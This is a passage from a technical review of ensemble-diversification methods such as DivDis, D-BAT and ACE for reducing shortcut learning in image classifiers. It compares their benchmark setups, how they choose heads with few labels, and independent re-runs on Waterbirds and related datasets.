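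The weight on the disagreement penalty seems to explain little of the pattern. Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 for D-BAT, while Pagliardini and colleagues never chose one above 1, and a heavy weight should hurt D-BAT more at a mix rate of 50% than at 100%. But when Benoit and colleagues used labeled balanced data to pick the best weight for each mix rate on the vehicle dominoes, the pattern barely changed. Adding more heads didn't help either.

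The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where the task was to classify hair color with gender as the shortcut. These are average accuracies:

| Method | Mix rate 100% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 ± 0.3% | 82.8 ± 0.2% | 74.6 ± 0.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 ± 0.2% | 86.1 ± 0.1% | 73.2 ± 0.4% |

Each method scores only 1 to 2 points higher at its predicted mix rate, and DivDis-Seq matches D-BAT even at 100%. Scores fall more at 0%, where the target data contain no mismatched images, so on this dataset having some mismatched images mattered far more than having the ideal number.

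Imbalance may explain part of this. In Daniels and colleagues' version of the task, 98% of the target images at a mix rate of 100% show dark-haired women. Hair color and gender are therefore almost constant, and the mutual information of the correct pair is only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for balanced features. If Benoit and colleagues' target data were similarly imbalanced, DivDis-Seq would have penalized the correct pair only slightly. Average accuracy could also hide larger changes among blond men.

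### ACE across six datasets

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE 0.1, ACE 0.5, DivDis, D-BAT and ERM three times each at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Their six datasets were points in a plane, the two kinds of domino, and their complete-correlation versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The main score is the gain over ERM in accuracy on *both* features, averaged over the datasets. Oracle selection matched heads to features.

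| Method | Where it did best | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.1 | 10%, ahead of every other method | Accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE 0.5 | 50% and above, ahead of every other method | Below 50% |
| DivDis | 50% | On either side of 50% |
| D-BAT | 100% | Below 100%, with a low median throughout |

ACE 0.1 declines even though its loss is proper at all five mix rates, probably because of the weak guarantee described above. At high mix rates, a low bound leaves most of the real disagreements out of the loss, so many wrong pairs also score well. A user who chose a very low bound for safety would therefore lose accuracy.

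ACE 0.5 doesn't seem to fail on every dataset when the mix rate is below its bound of 50%. As noted earlier, it had roughly the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI even at those rates. Its poor aggregate score there must therefore come mostly from the three simpler datasets or from its accuracy on the shortcut, which a user would discard anyway.

Raising the bound gradually from zero during training helped ACE 0.5 substantially at low mix rates but made little difference to ACE 0.1. Setting a separate bound for each direction of disagreement worked better on the balanced datasets, while pooling the directions worked better on the imbalanced ones. So a user of ACE needs some idea of how common the disagreements are and how they divide between the two directions.

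Daniels and colleagues suggest a different cause for D-BAT's low median. The method relies on its first model to learn one feature cleanly. If neither feature is much simpler than the other, the first model can learn a blend of the two, and training a second model to contradict that blend doesn't isolate either feature. They also tuned the penalty weights only at each dataset's default mix rate, usually near 50%, which is far from the rate where D-BAT does best.

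The mix rate also affects whether a user can tune these methods without target labels. Daniels and colleagues found that, for ACE, test accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with total validation loss (source loss plus disagreement penalty). For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of this correlation depended on the mix rate. Source loss alone did not predict test accuracy for DivDis, which contradicts the tuning advice from standard Waterbirds. For ACE, a lower source loss tended to go with worse test accuracy.

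### Which methods the original benchmarks favored

In the original DivDis benchmarks, Lee and colleagues used dominoes, collages and Waterbirds images as target data. The features were independent in all three, which is close to ideal for the DivDis penalty. DivDis scored 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC under these conditions.

For CelebA and MultiNLI, Lee and colleagues used the existing validation sets without balancing them. Under complete correlation, DivDis scored lower than ERM only on CelebA's wavy-hair task, which used one of these unbalanced sets. But for chest X-rays, they sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do this only if someone had already identified drains as a shortcut and recorded which images showed one.

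D-BAT's benchmarks suited it less consistently, since the colored digits were close to its ideal mix rate but the dominoes were not. Benoit and colleagues' results suggest that its 73.3% on dominoes with vehicles would have been higher with only mismatched images. (Changing the categories in the unlabeled pictures lowered that score further, so the mix rate is not the only property that matters.)

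Benoit and colleagues suggest dealing with the problem either by combining the D-BAT and DivDis penalties in proportions that depend on an estimate of the mix rate, or by collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate. They tested neither, and both require information about the shortcut that a user may not have. They also found that the best network depends on the unlabeled data, so changing the data could mean repeating the search for a network.

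### Estimating the mix rate from validation loss

Daniels and colleagues tried to estimate the mix rate without target labels by training ACE repeatedly with different bounds and comparing the validation losses. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so the losses should be similar as long as the bound is below the true mix rate. Once the bound exceeds it, the selection includes inputs on which the features agree, and the loss should rise. The user then picks the highest bound before the rise.

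They tested this on four image datasets, varying both the overall bound and the bound for the rarer direction of disagreement. The validation loss gave a very strong signal on the two domino datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA, which more closely resemble real use.

Choosing a single bound from the curve requires a threshold for how much of a rise is too much. Daniels and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracies, so the experiment doesn't show that a user without this information would pick a good bound. They also describe the threshold inconsistently, as the 20th percentile of the estimated losses in one place and as 20% of the range of losses in another. The search also requires many training runs.

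A more basic difficulty is that the validation loss may not rise when it should. Daniels and colleagues warn that ACE shares D-BAT's weakness, because its heads can also use an unrelated feature to disagree. The heads can then disagree confidently on more inputs than are really mismatched, which would keep the loss low and make the estimated mix rate too high.

### Generating the unlabeled images

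If suitable target data aren't available, a user might try to generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. The method, DiffDiv, trains this model only on the completely correlated source data. Because the model learns imperfectly, some of its images combine features in ways that never occur in the source, such as a heart in a color that the source always pairs with another shape. DiffDiv applies a disagreement penalty to 3,000 of these images.

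They tested it on colored shapes, where the shortcut was color, and on two collections of faces, UTKFace and CelebA, where the shortcuts were ethnicity and pale skin. Each ensemble contained 100 ResNet-18 networks, and they tried five penalties, including one adapted from DivDis. They classed each network by the feature on which it was most accurate. The table gives the share of networks classed under a feature other than the shortcut.

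| Unlabeled images | Penalty | Colored shapes | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated | Adapted from DivDis | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Real, uncorrelated | Adapted from DivDis | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Generated | Best of the five | 11% | 23% | 9% |
| Real, uncorrelated | Best of the five | 16% | 38% | 14% |

At least 77% of the networks trained with generated images still relied mainly on the shortcut. Real images worked somewhat better, but most networks trained with them still relied mainly on it too. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images are enough to remove dependence on the shortcut, but the table supports a weaker claim.

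The size of the ensemble may be part of the reason. The shapes have four features and the faces two or three, so 100 networks can't all be independent by using different features. More unlabeled data can also help. On UTKFace, increasing the number of real images to match the training set raised the share for the DivDis penalty from 6% to 24%.

A user needs only one good network, so it would be acceptable for only a small share to avoid the shortcut if those networks had learned the other features well, but the evidence that they did is weak. Accuracy on the features other than the shortcut rose by between 0.5 and 8.2 points, depending on the dataset and the penalty. In an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), 46% of the UTKFace networks trained with one penalty stopped relying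 on the shortcut, but average accuracy on images like the training data fell from 93.1% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these networks had apparently stopped relying on the shortcut without learning much else.

Researchers who generate the images still have to control the mix rate. A diffusion model trained too briefly produces many new combinations but poor images, and one trained too long reproduces the original correlation. Scimeca and colleagues used models trained for 100 epochs on the shapes, 800 on UTKFace and 1,200 on CelebA. To measure how many generated shapes had new combinations, they needed a classifier trained on the full, uncorrelated dataset. They suggest that a user could instead stop training when the ensemble becomes most diverse with the least loss of accuracy. But they also set the weight on each penalty using real uncorrelated images, which the method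 is supposed to replace.

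## Are the comparisons with group-robust methods fair?

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train on unlabeled target data, which can change their scores a great deal. The group-robust methods in the same tables never train on this data, but they often use other information, such as background labels for each image. Readers need to know what information each method used to judge whether a comparison is fair.

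### What each method received

The table covers the Waterbirds experiments, both standard and with complete correlation. The Waterbirds validation set counts as target data here because it has the same even mixture of backgrounds as the test set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels for tuning | Unlabeled target inputs | Target labels for tuning | Target labels for choosing a head | Pretraining |
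|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Depends on the paper | No | Depends on the paper | No heads to choose | Usually ImageNet |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No heads to choose | Usually ImageNet |
| JTT | No | Yes | No | Yes | No heads to choose | Usually ImageNet |
| DFR | For the last layer | Yes | No | Yes, and for the last layer | No heads to choose | ImageNet |
| DivDis | No | In one of two versions | Yes | Yes, on the standard version | 16 | Not stated |
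| D-BAT | No | No | Yes | Yes | The whole validation set | Not stated |
| ACE | No | No | Yes | No | Test labels (oracle) | Not stated |

Much of the difference between the scores in the table is due to how many labels each method uses from the same 1,199 validation images. Group DRO, JTT and DFR use the bird and background labels for every image. D-BAT uses all the bird labels, and DivDis needs bird labels for just 16 images to choose a head.

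The table has no column for one kind of help, a validation set with balanced groups. Luo and colleagues count such a set as prior information in itself, and they designed SAGE to work without one. DivDis doesn't need to know which validation images are mismatched, but it does benefit from half of them being mismatched.

Computing power is a smaller concern. Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, because the network processes both a source batch and a target batch. JTT and D-BAT each train two networks.

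### The case for the published comparisons

Lee and colleagues argue that choosing a head with a few target labels uses no information that earlier methods lacked, since LfF and JTT already use labeled target data for tuning. The two uses are similar. A researcher tuning JTT trains several models and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy on 1,199 images with bird and background labels. A DivDis user keeps the better of two heads, using only bird labels for about 16 images.

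The labels used to choose a head also can't explain the DivDis lead on Waterbirds-CC. Applying the same selection step to an ordinary two-network ensemble raised its worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Lee and colleagues present the comparison in their complete-correlation results as uneven. They call the group-robust methods a "naïve" point of comparison and say they expected these methods to fail, because the methods were designed for weaker correlations and don't use unlabeled target data. They also describe the DivDis lead as up to 35 points, which is its lead over Group DRO, the best rival on Waterbirds-CC. The lead would have been 75 points if they had measured it from their unusually low ERM score.

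### The case against them

The scores on Waterbirds-CC show that reweighting the source data can't replace seeing the target data. But no rival method in that table had any target data, so the scores don't show that making heads disagree is the best way to use it, and a warning in the text doesn't change that.

The 16 labels are also more informative than 16 random ones, because DivDis selects the images on which its heads disagree most. If one head relies on the bird and the other on the background, nearly all 16 images will be waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the two groups missing from the source data. A random sample of 16 would contain about eight such images. Sixteen are probably too few to train a good classifier, but they are plenty for choosing between the two heads.

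Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by giving ERM and DFR up to 128 labeled target images on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, and DivDis still needed fewer labels. But only DivDis could also train on the unlabeled images.

On the standard benchmarks, DivDis sometimes had more information about the target data than the method it was compared with and still scored lower. When Lee and colleagues tuned it by worst-group accuracy, DivDis had the same kind of tuning labels as JTT, plus the unlabeled images and the labels for choosing a head. It scored 1 point below JTT on Waterbirds and 26 points below on CelebA.

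In the comparison without group labels, DivDis beat JTT by 18.5 points on Waterbirds, but the two methods may have been tuned on different measures. Lee and colleagues took JTT's score from Liu and colleagues, who reported average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set. If Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on that average, mismatched images counted for only 5% of its tuning measure. Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis on average accuracy on target data, where mismatched images count for half. JTT may therefore have lost partly because its tuning gave so little weight to errors on mismatched images. DivDis would probably still lead if both methods used the same measure, though, because the DivDis settings that did well on target data also did well on held-out source data, where few images are mismatched.

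### Choosing a head with the answers in hand

Some papers skip the problem of choosing a head. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* assumes an oracle that always picks the best one, because Benoit and colleagues wanted to study the training stage by itself. Daniels and colleagues also use test labels to match heads to features. The resulting scores are upper limits on what a user would get.

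With two heads, oracle selection should usually give only slightly higher average accuracy than selection with a few labels. Suppose that the heads disagree on half the target images and that a user keeps the one that classifies more of 16 random images correctly. The user will nearly always pick the better head if it is much better, and a wrong choice lowers accuracy only slightly if the two are about equally good. By a normal approximation, the expected drop in accuracy is at most about 3 points, whatever the gap between the heads. Oracle selection therefore can't explain a lead of 20 or 30 points in average accuracy.

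Worst-group accuracy could suffer more. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation set, so a random sample of 16 images has only a 14% chance of including at least one. A head that misclassifies every blond man could have almost the same average accuracy as a head that follows hair color, and a user could easily pick the wrong one. Active querying would help because the two heads would disagree mainly on blond men. An oracle score doesn't measure how much the choice of query matters.

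Pagliardini and colleagues choose models using labeled validation data in which the shortcut is random, so their selection comes close to an oracle even though it doesn't use test labels. On Waterbirds, they similarly choose the penalty weight by validation accuracy averaged over the two models. The first model is trained the ordinary way whatever the weight, so this in effect picks the weight that makes the second model most accurate on target data.

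The D-BAT experiments apply the same selection step to the ERM baseline, which makes that comparison fairer. But selection can't help much when both ERM networks rely on the same shortcut. A user with enough labeled target data for selection could also try training on it, as DFR does, and the D-BAT experiments don't include that alternative.

### Is 16 labels enough?

The formula that Lee and colleagues derived for random querying seems to call for far more labels than they used. For two heads ($N=2$) whose accuracies are 30 points apart ($\Delta=0.3$) and a 5% chance of error ($\delta=0.05$),

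$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2(\ln 4-\ln 0.05)}{0.3^2}\approx 97.4,$$

which means 98 labels. Their experiments typically used 16 labels with active querying. Both numbers can be right, because 98 labels are enough for any two heads this far apart, and most pairs need far fewer.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With $m$ random labels, the chance that a head's measured accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The best head can lose only if at least one measurement is wrong by half the gap or more. Setting $\varepsilon=\Delta/2$ and adding up the chances for all $N$ heads gives

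$$P(\text{wrong head})\le 2N e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

This argument treats the errors in the two accuracy measurements separately, although both heads classify the same images. In a two-class task, heads that agree on an image are either both right or both wrong, so that image can't affect which one is more accurate. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the heads lowers the number of labels required from 98 to 67.

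Even 67 is conservative for a typical pair. Suppose the heads disagree on half the target images and the better one is right on 80% of those, which makes it 30 points more accurate overall. An exact calculation gives a 97% chance of picking the better head with 16 random labels. If all 16 labels come from images on which the heads disagree, the chance rises above 99%. Most of the difference between 98 and 16 therefore arises because the formula is conservative, and active querying adds a little more certainty.

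The 99% figure depends on the labeled images being typical of those on which the heads disagree. Active querying picks the images on which the predictions are farthest apart, and these may be unusual. A head could do well on them and badly on the rest, and the formula doesn't rule this out because it applies only when the images to label are chosen at random. The formula also concerns average accuracy, and the head with the best average may not be the best for the worst group.

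The number of labels needed grows only slowly as heads are added. With 64 heads and the same 30-point gap, the formula gives 175 labels. A smaller gap requires many more, with 877 labels for two heads 10 points apart, although choosing the wrong head then matters less.

### The dispute over tuning

Lee and colleagues found that tuning DivDis on labeled source data works well enough on standard Waterbirds and CelebA. This matters because needing only 16 labeled target images to choose a head would be a small advantage if users had to label hundreds to tune the method.

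Daniels and colleagues expected tuning with source loss to fail under complete correlation, and in their experiments source loss didn't predict DivDis's test accuracy. They tune with total validation loss instead, which includes the disagreement penalty.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. A head that uses only the background misclassifies about 5% of held-out images on standard Waterbirds but none when the correlation is complete, so source accuracy gives some evidence about the shortcut only in the standard version. The two studies also used different measures. Lee and colleagues compared source accuracy with accuracy on the intended feature, while Daniels and colleagues compared source loss with error on both the intended feature and the shortcut. A more direct test would repeat the original DivDis tuning experiment on Waterbirds-CC.

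Even so, Daniels and colleagues' objection holds when the correlation is complete, because source accuracy doesn't show when the disagreement penalty is too weak to stop both heads from learning the background. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose the very different weights they used on Waterbirds-CC and MultiNLI-CC.

Total validation loss can detect a weak penalty, but for DivDis its usefulness depends on the mix rate. If every pair of heads fits the source data perfectly, the total loss equals the mutual information between the heads. With balanced features, this loss clearly favors the correct pair at a mix rate of 50%, but at 100% the correct pair and two copies of the shortcut have the same loss. That would explain why total validation loss predicted DivDis's test error better at some mix rates than at others.

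Model selection was harder for D-BAT. On standard Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues found that selecting models by total validation loss gave extremely poor results, probably because D-BAT can overfit the disagreement penalty, so they used source accuracy instead. In their complete-correlation experiments, they used source loss to choose which version from a training run to keep, but still set the penalty weight by total validation loss.

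Tuning without target labels may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage. It gave a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, while Pagliardini and colleagues had used labeled target data to choose 0.0001 on standard Waterbirds. The datasets and training setups differ, so the best weights could differ too, but a 1,500-fold difference is large. The tuning rule is fair, but it favors ACE, whose loss was designed to be tuned without target labels, over DivDis and D-BAT, whose losses weren't.

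### When rivals also had unlabeled data

Two of the DivDis experiments compare it with other methods that also trained on unlabeled data. One uses Camelyon17, which contains small images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumors in images from a hospital that contributed no labeled training data. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, and a classifier can come to rely on those differences, even though the dataset has no deliberately added shortcut.

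Lee and colleagues had 455,954 labeled images and 600,030 unlabeled ones. They compared DivDis with five published methods that use unlabeled data in other ways.

| Method | Use of the unlabeled images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | Trains a network on its own predictions | 67.7 ± 8.2% |
| DANN | Makes source and target features hard to tell apart | 68.4 ± 9.2% |
| FixMatch | Trains on confident predictions, using altered copies of the images | 71.0 ± 4.9% |
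| CORAL | Matches correlations between features in source and target | 77.9 ± 6.6% |
| NoisyStudent | Trains a new network on an earlier network's predictions, with noise added | 86.7 ± 1.7% |
| DivDis | Makes heads disagree | 90.4 ± 1.8% |

DivDis leads NoisyStudent by 3.7 points, about twice the reported spread of either score. This is much better evidence that disagreement helps than a win over a method with no target data, but the two methods still didn't have quite the same information. DivDis normally gets 16 labels for choosing a head, and Lee and colleagues mention no exception for Camelyon17.

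The unlabeled images may also have differed, possibly to the disadvantage of DivDis. Lee and colleagues used the official unlabeled validation set, and Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the validation and test images come from different hospitals. The other methods' scores come from an earlier benchmark paper. If those methods were trained on images from the test hospital, their training data was more relevant to the test than the data used for DivDis.

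In Pagliardini and colleagues' tests, D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital, compared with 80.3% for ERM. The DivDis score of 90.4% falls between the two D-BAT scores, but the experiments differed in other ways, including how the researchers chose between the two classifiers, so the results don't show which method is better. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the D-BAT model by its accuracy on labeled images from the validation hospital, which is realistic because it requires no labels from the test hospital.

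The ERM score shows why combining results from different papers is risky. ERM scored 80.3%, higher than four of the five rivals in the table, although it used no unlabeled images. Either those four methods made poor use of the extra data, or their networks and training were worse.

The other test is the comparison with pseudo-labeling on chest X-rays, described earlier only for sick patients without a drain. The table adds Lee and colleagues' results for all patients and for those with a drain.

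| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all patients | AUC, sick patients with a drain | AUC, sick patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis has the highest AUC on patients who haven't yet had treatment, the group that matters most. Its lead over pseudo-labeling there is 0.016, and the reported spreads are 0.001 for DivDis and 0.007 for pseudo-labeling, so the gain is probably real, though small. ERM's AUC is 0.187 lower for patients without a drain than for patients with one, and DivDis reduces this difference to 0.165. The remaining difference could come from continued reliance on drains, or from untreated cases being harder to recognize.

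Most of the 3.6-point difference in accuracy between DivDis and pseudo-labeling probably comes from a better cutoff for outputting "collapsed lung", not from better recognition of the disease. Accuracy depends on that cutoff but AUC doesn't, and the two methods have almost the same overall AUC.

DivDis also had some indirect help from labels of the shortcut, which Lee and colleagues needed to balance the unlabeled X-rays.

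### The missing test on Waterbirds and CelebA

Neither of these tests includes a group-robust method or a complete correlation. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Lee and colleagues, Pagliardini and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues don't report training a group-robust method, or a standard method for unlabeled data, on the same target images as the diverse ensemble. The closest result with complete correlation comes from dominoes, where Pagliardini and colleagues couldn't get asymmetric tri-training, a method that uses unlabeled target data, to learn the harder digit.

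A fair comparison on Waterbirds-CC would give every method the 4,555 source images, the 1,199 unlabeled validation images, 16 bird labels, and the same pretrained network and stopping rule. The methods compared with DivDis could include pseudo-labeling, NoisyStudent and a version of DFR that trains its features on the unlabeled images before using the 16 labels for its last layer. Since DivDis selects which images to label, the other methods should also be able to select theirs, for example by picking images on which the members of an ordinary ensemble disagree.

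DivDis would probably stay ahead. Pseudo-labeling would start with a network that relies heavily on the background, so it would label many waterbirds on land as landbirds, and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake. Daniels and colleagues cite a proof that training on a network's own predictions can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but the proof assumes that the network already favors the intended feature.

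Methods such as DANN, which make source and target features look alike, face a different objection. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that a classifier that uses only a digit's color can treat the source and target data alike and still give the wrong labels. The same should be true of a classifier that uses only the background, because both datasets contain the same two kinds of background.

These arguments apply to networks that rely almost entirely on the shortcut, which pretrained networks on Waterbirds-CC don't do. Worst-group accuracy was a third or more in most of the ERM experiments, so some of the predictions on mismatched images would be correct from the start. If pseudo-labeling still scored close to ERM, most of the DivDis lead would be due to disagreement, but if pseudo-labeling reached 60% or 70%, much of the lead would be due to the unlabeled images themselves.

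## What happened when other researchers re-ran the methods

Most of the scores so far come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Three other groups have since run these methods on versions of Waterbirds. Their DivDis scores range from slightly above the original score to 18 points below it, and one D-BAT score is lower than the score from ordinary training.

### A lower score on standard Waterbirds

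Daniels and colleagues designed ACE for training data with complete correlation, but they also tested it on the standard Waterbirds training set, with the 240 counterexamples left in. They ran DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training (ERM) for comparison.

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst-group accuracy, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
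| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis, depending on how they tuned it, so the new score of 67.7% is 13 to 18 points lower. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, as in the paper's other experiments, the new score has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though three runs are too few to rule it out.

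The ERM score is also unusually low, about 9 points below the lowest of the ERM scores discussed earlier for standard Waterbirds. Something in the new setup seems to have hurt both methods. DivDis still beat ERM by 16.6 points, so its improvement over ordinary training held up even though its score was lower than originally reported. The original DivDis scores are a smaller 8 to 13 points above the 72.6% that the JTT paper reports for an ordinary network.

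ACE 0.5 beat DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, a difference well within the variation between DivDis runs. Its 18-point lead in classifying the background is much clearer, but someone who wants a bird classifier would discard the background head.

### What could explain the gap

The two DivDis experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
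| Tuning | Worst-group or average accuracy on labeled target data | Total validation loss, with no target labels |
| Penalty weights | 16 combinations tried on standard Waterbirds | One weight, 6, tuned on Waterbirds-CC |
| Training | Optimizer and epochs missing from the list of settings | AdamW optimizer, 5 epochs |
| Head assignment | 16 actively chosen labels | Labeled test data |

The short training is a plausible cause because it would also affect ERM. Five epochs with 32 source images per batch is only about 750 updates. Another group that ran the DivDis code on Waterbirds trained for 100 epochs with a different optimizer, SGD.

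Tuning without target labels could also have lowered both scores, though it should lower DivDis's by only a few points if Lee and colleagues are right that source accuracy is a good guide for tuning on this dataset. The method of choosing a head is unlikely to explain the drop, because labeled test data should identify the head that classifies birds at least as reliably as 16 labels do.

A fifth possible difference is the label-proportion penalty, which stops a DivDis head from outputting "landbird" too often. Daniels and colleagues list a single penalty weight for DivDis and describe only the mutual-information term. If they left out the label-proportion penalty, accuracy would probably fall most on waterbirds, which is consistent with the scores. If the worst group were landbirds on water, which make up 38.9% of the test images, an accuracy of 67.7% on them would mean a test-set average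 of at most 87.4%. The reported average is 91.0%, so the worst group must usually have been one of the two waterbird groups.

D-BAT's result is harder to trust. Its average accuracy of 60.2% is below the 77.8% that a classifier would get by always outputting "landbird". Pagliardini and colleagues trained their Waterbirds networks for 300 epochs, while Daniels and colleagues split five epochs evenly between the two D-BAT models. Their way of assigning heads, which matches one model to the bird and the other to the background, may also have hurt D-BAT. D-BAT's first model gets ordinary training, so a user who kept whichever model classified birds better should do about as well as ERM.

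In a further experiment, Daniels and colleagues trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 50.3%. This fits their suggestion that D-BAT does badly when its first model learns a blend of two features. DivDis's worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.9%, so a weak background head probably did not limit it.

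The researchers who did this re-run were also proposing a rival method, ACE. Two of them, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending". These interests are not evidence of error, and the paper reports that ACE 0.1 scored below DivDis. But researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method, and the tuning rule here suited ACE better than its rivals.

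### A score close to the original

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher score for DivDis on standard Waterbirds. With four ensemble members and oracle selection, DivDis reached 87.2% on the worst group. Combining the members' predictions instead of choosing one member lowered this to 78.3%, as one would expect if some members relied on the background. The 87.2% result shows that another group could reach the original range, but not that DivDis is better than Lee and colleagues reported, because Lee's group used two heads and only 16 labels to choose between them.

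Rubinstein and colleagues also proposed a rival method, SED, which makes networks disagree on difficult training images and needs no unlabeled target data. For their main experiments, they re-implemented DivDis and the D-BAT loss on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, with five members in each ensemble. They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. A single network scored 37.9%. The combined predictions scored 36.3% for DivDis, 37.8% for the D-BAT loss and 43.0% for SED.

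The two older penalties barely made the networks disagree. On slightly corrupted images, the five members gave an average of 1.04 different answers with either penalty, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. This may be partly because Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each network and froze the rest, so all the members shared the same features. They also trained the D-BAT models together, which Pagliardini and colleagues had found unstable. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether the penalties scale up with little compute than of the original methods.

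### The published code with ten different networks

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* contains the most thorough re-run. Benoit and colleagues used the DivDis and D-BAT teams' released code and had no rival method to promote. Most of them work at EPFL, the Swiss university where Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT, so they are more independent of DivDis than of D-BAT.

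The researchers re-ran the methods on two datasets, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles and has no deliberately added shortcut. The networks trained on its product pictures and clip art, then had to classify its real-world photographs.

Each method used two heads. For DivDis, the table shows the better head, as chosen by an oracle. For D-BAT, it shows the second model, and the ERM column shows the first. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two kinds of image network. MAE, DINO, MoCo-v2, SimCLRv2 and SwAV are ways of pretraining on unlabeled images, and "robust" means pretraining that makes a network resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. All the pretraining used ImageNet. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home.

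| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labeled images | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, labeled images | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
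| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

With the usual ResNet-50, pretrained on labeled images, DivDis scored 70.5 ± 4.7% on Waterbirds-CC, 12 points below the original 82.4% but still 40 points above ERM. D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues had never tested on this dataset, scored 67.7 ± 3.2% with no counterexamples. That is about twice the 33.1% it scored in Daniels and colleagues' experiment with 240 counterexamples, which strongly suggests that the lower score was due to the short training or the tuning rule in that experiment.

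Differences in setup could explain the 12-point drop. Benoit and colleagues turned off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies during training, because D-BAT doesn't use them. They also used a standard copy of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from scratch. Elsewhere in the same paper, DivDis with a pretrained ResNet-50 scores 81.3 ± 2.2% on a dataset labelled only "Waterbirds". It isn't clear whether this is the standard version or the complete-correlation one, but the score is close to the original result for either version.

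(The ERM column also bears on the conflicting baselines for Waterbirds-CC. An untrained ResNet-50 starting from random weights reached 8.6%, close to Lee and colleagues' 7.0%, but so did some pretrained networks.)

The choice of network strongly affects the results. Replacing the best network with the second best lowers D-BAT's score by 10.5 points on Waterbirds-CC and 17.3 on Office-Home, and DivDis's by 21.1 and 14.8. The best network differs between the datasets, and ImageNet accuracy predicts it poorly. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those tested but was never the best choice for either method.

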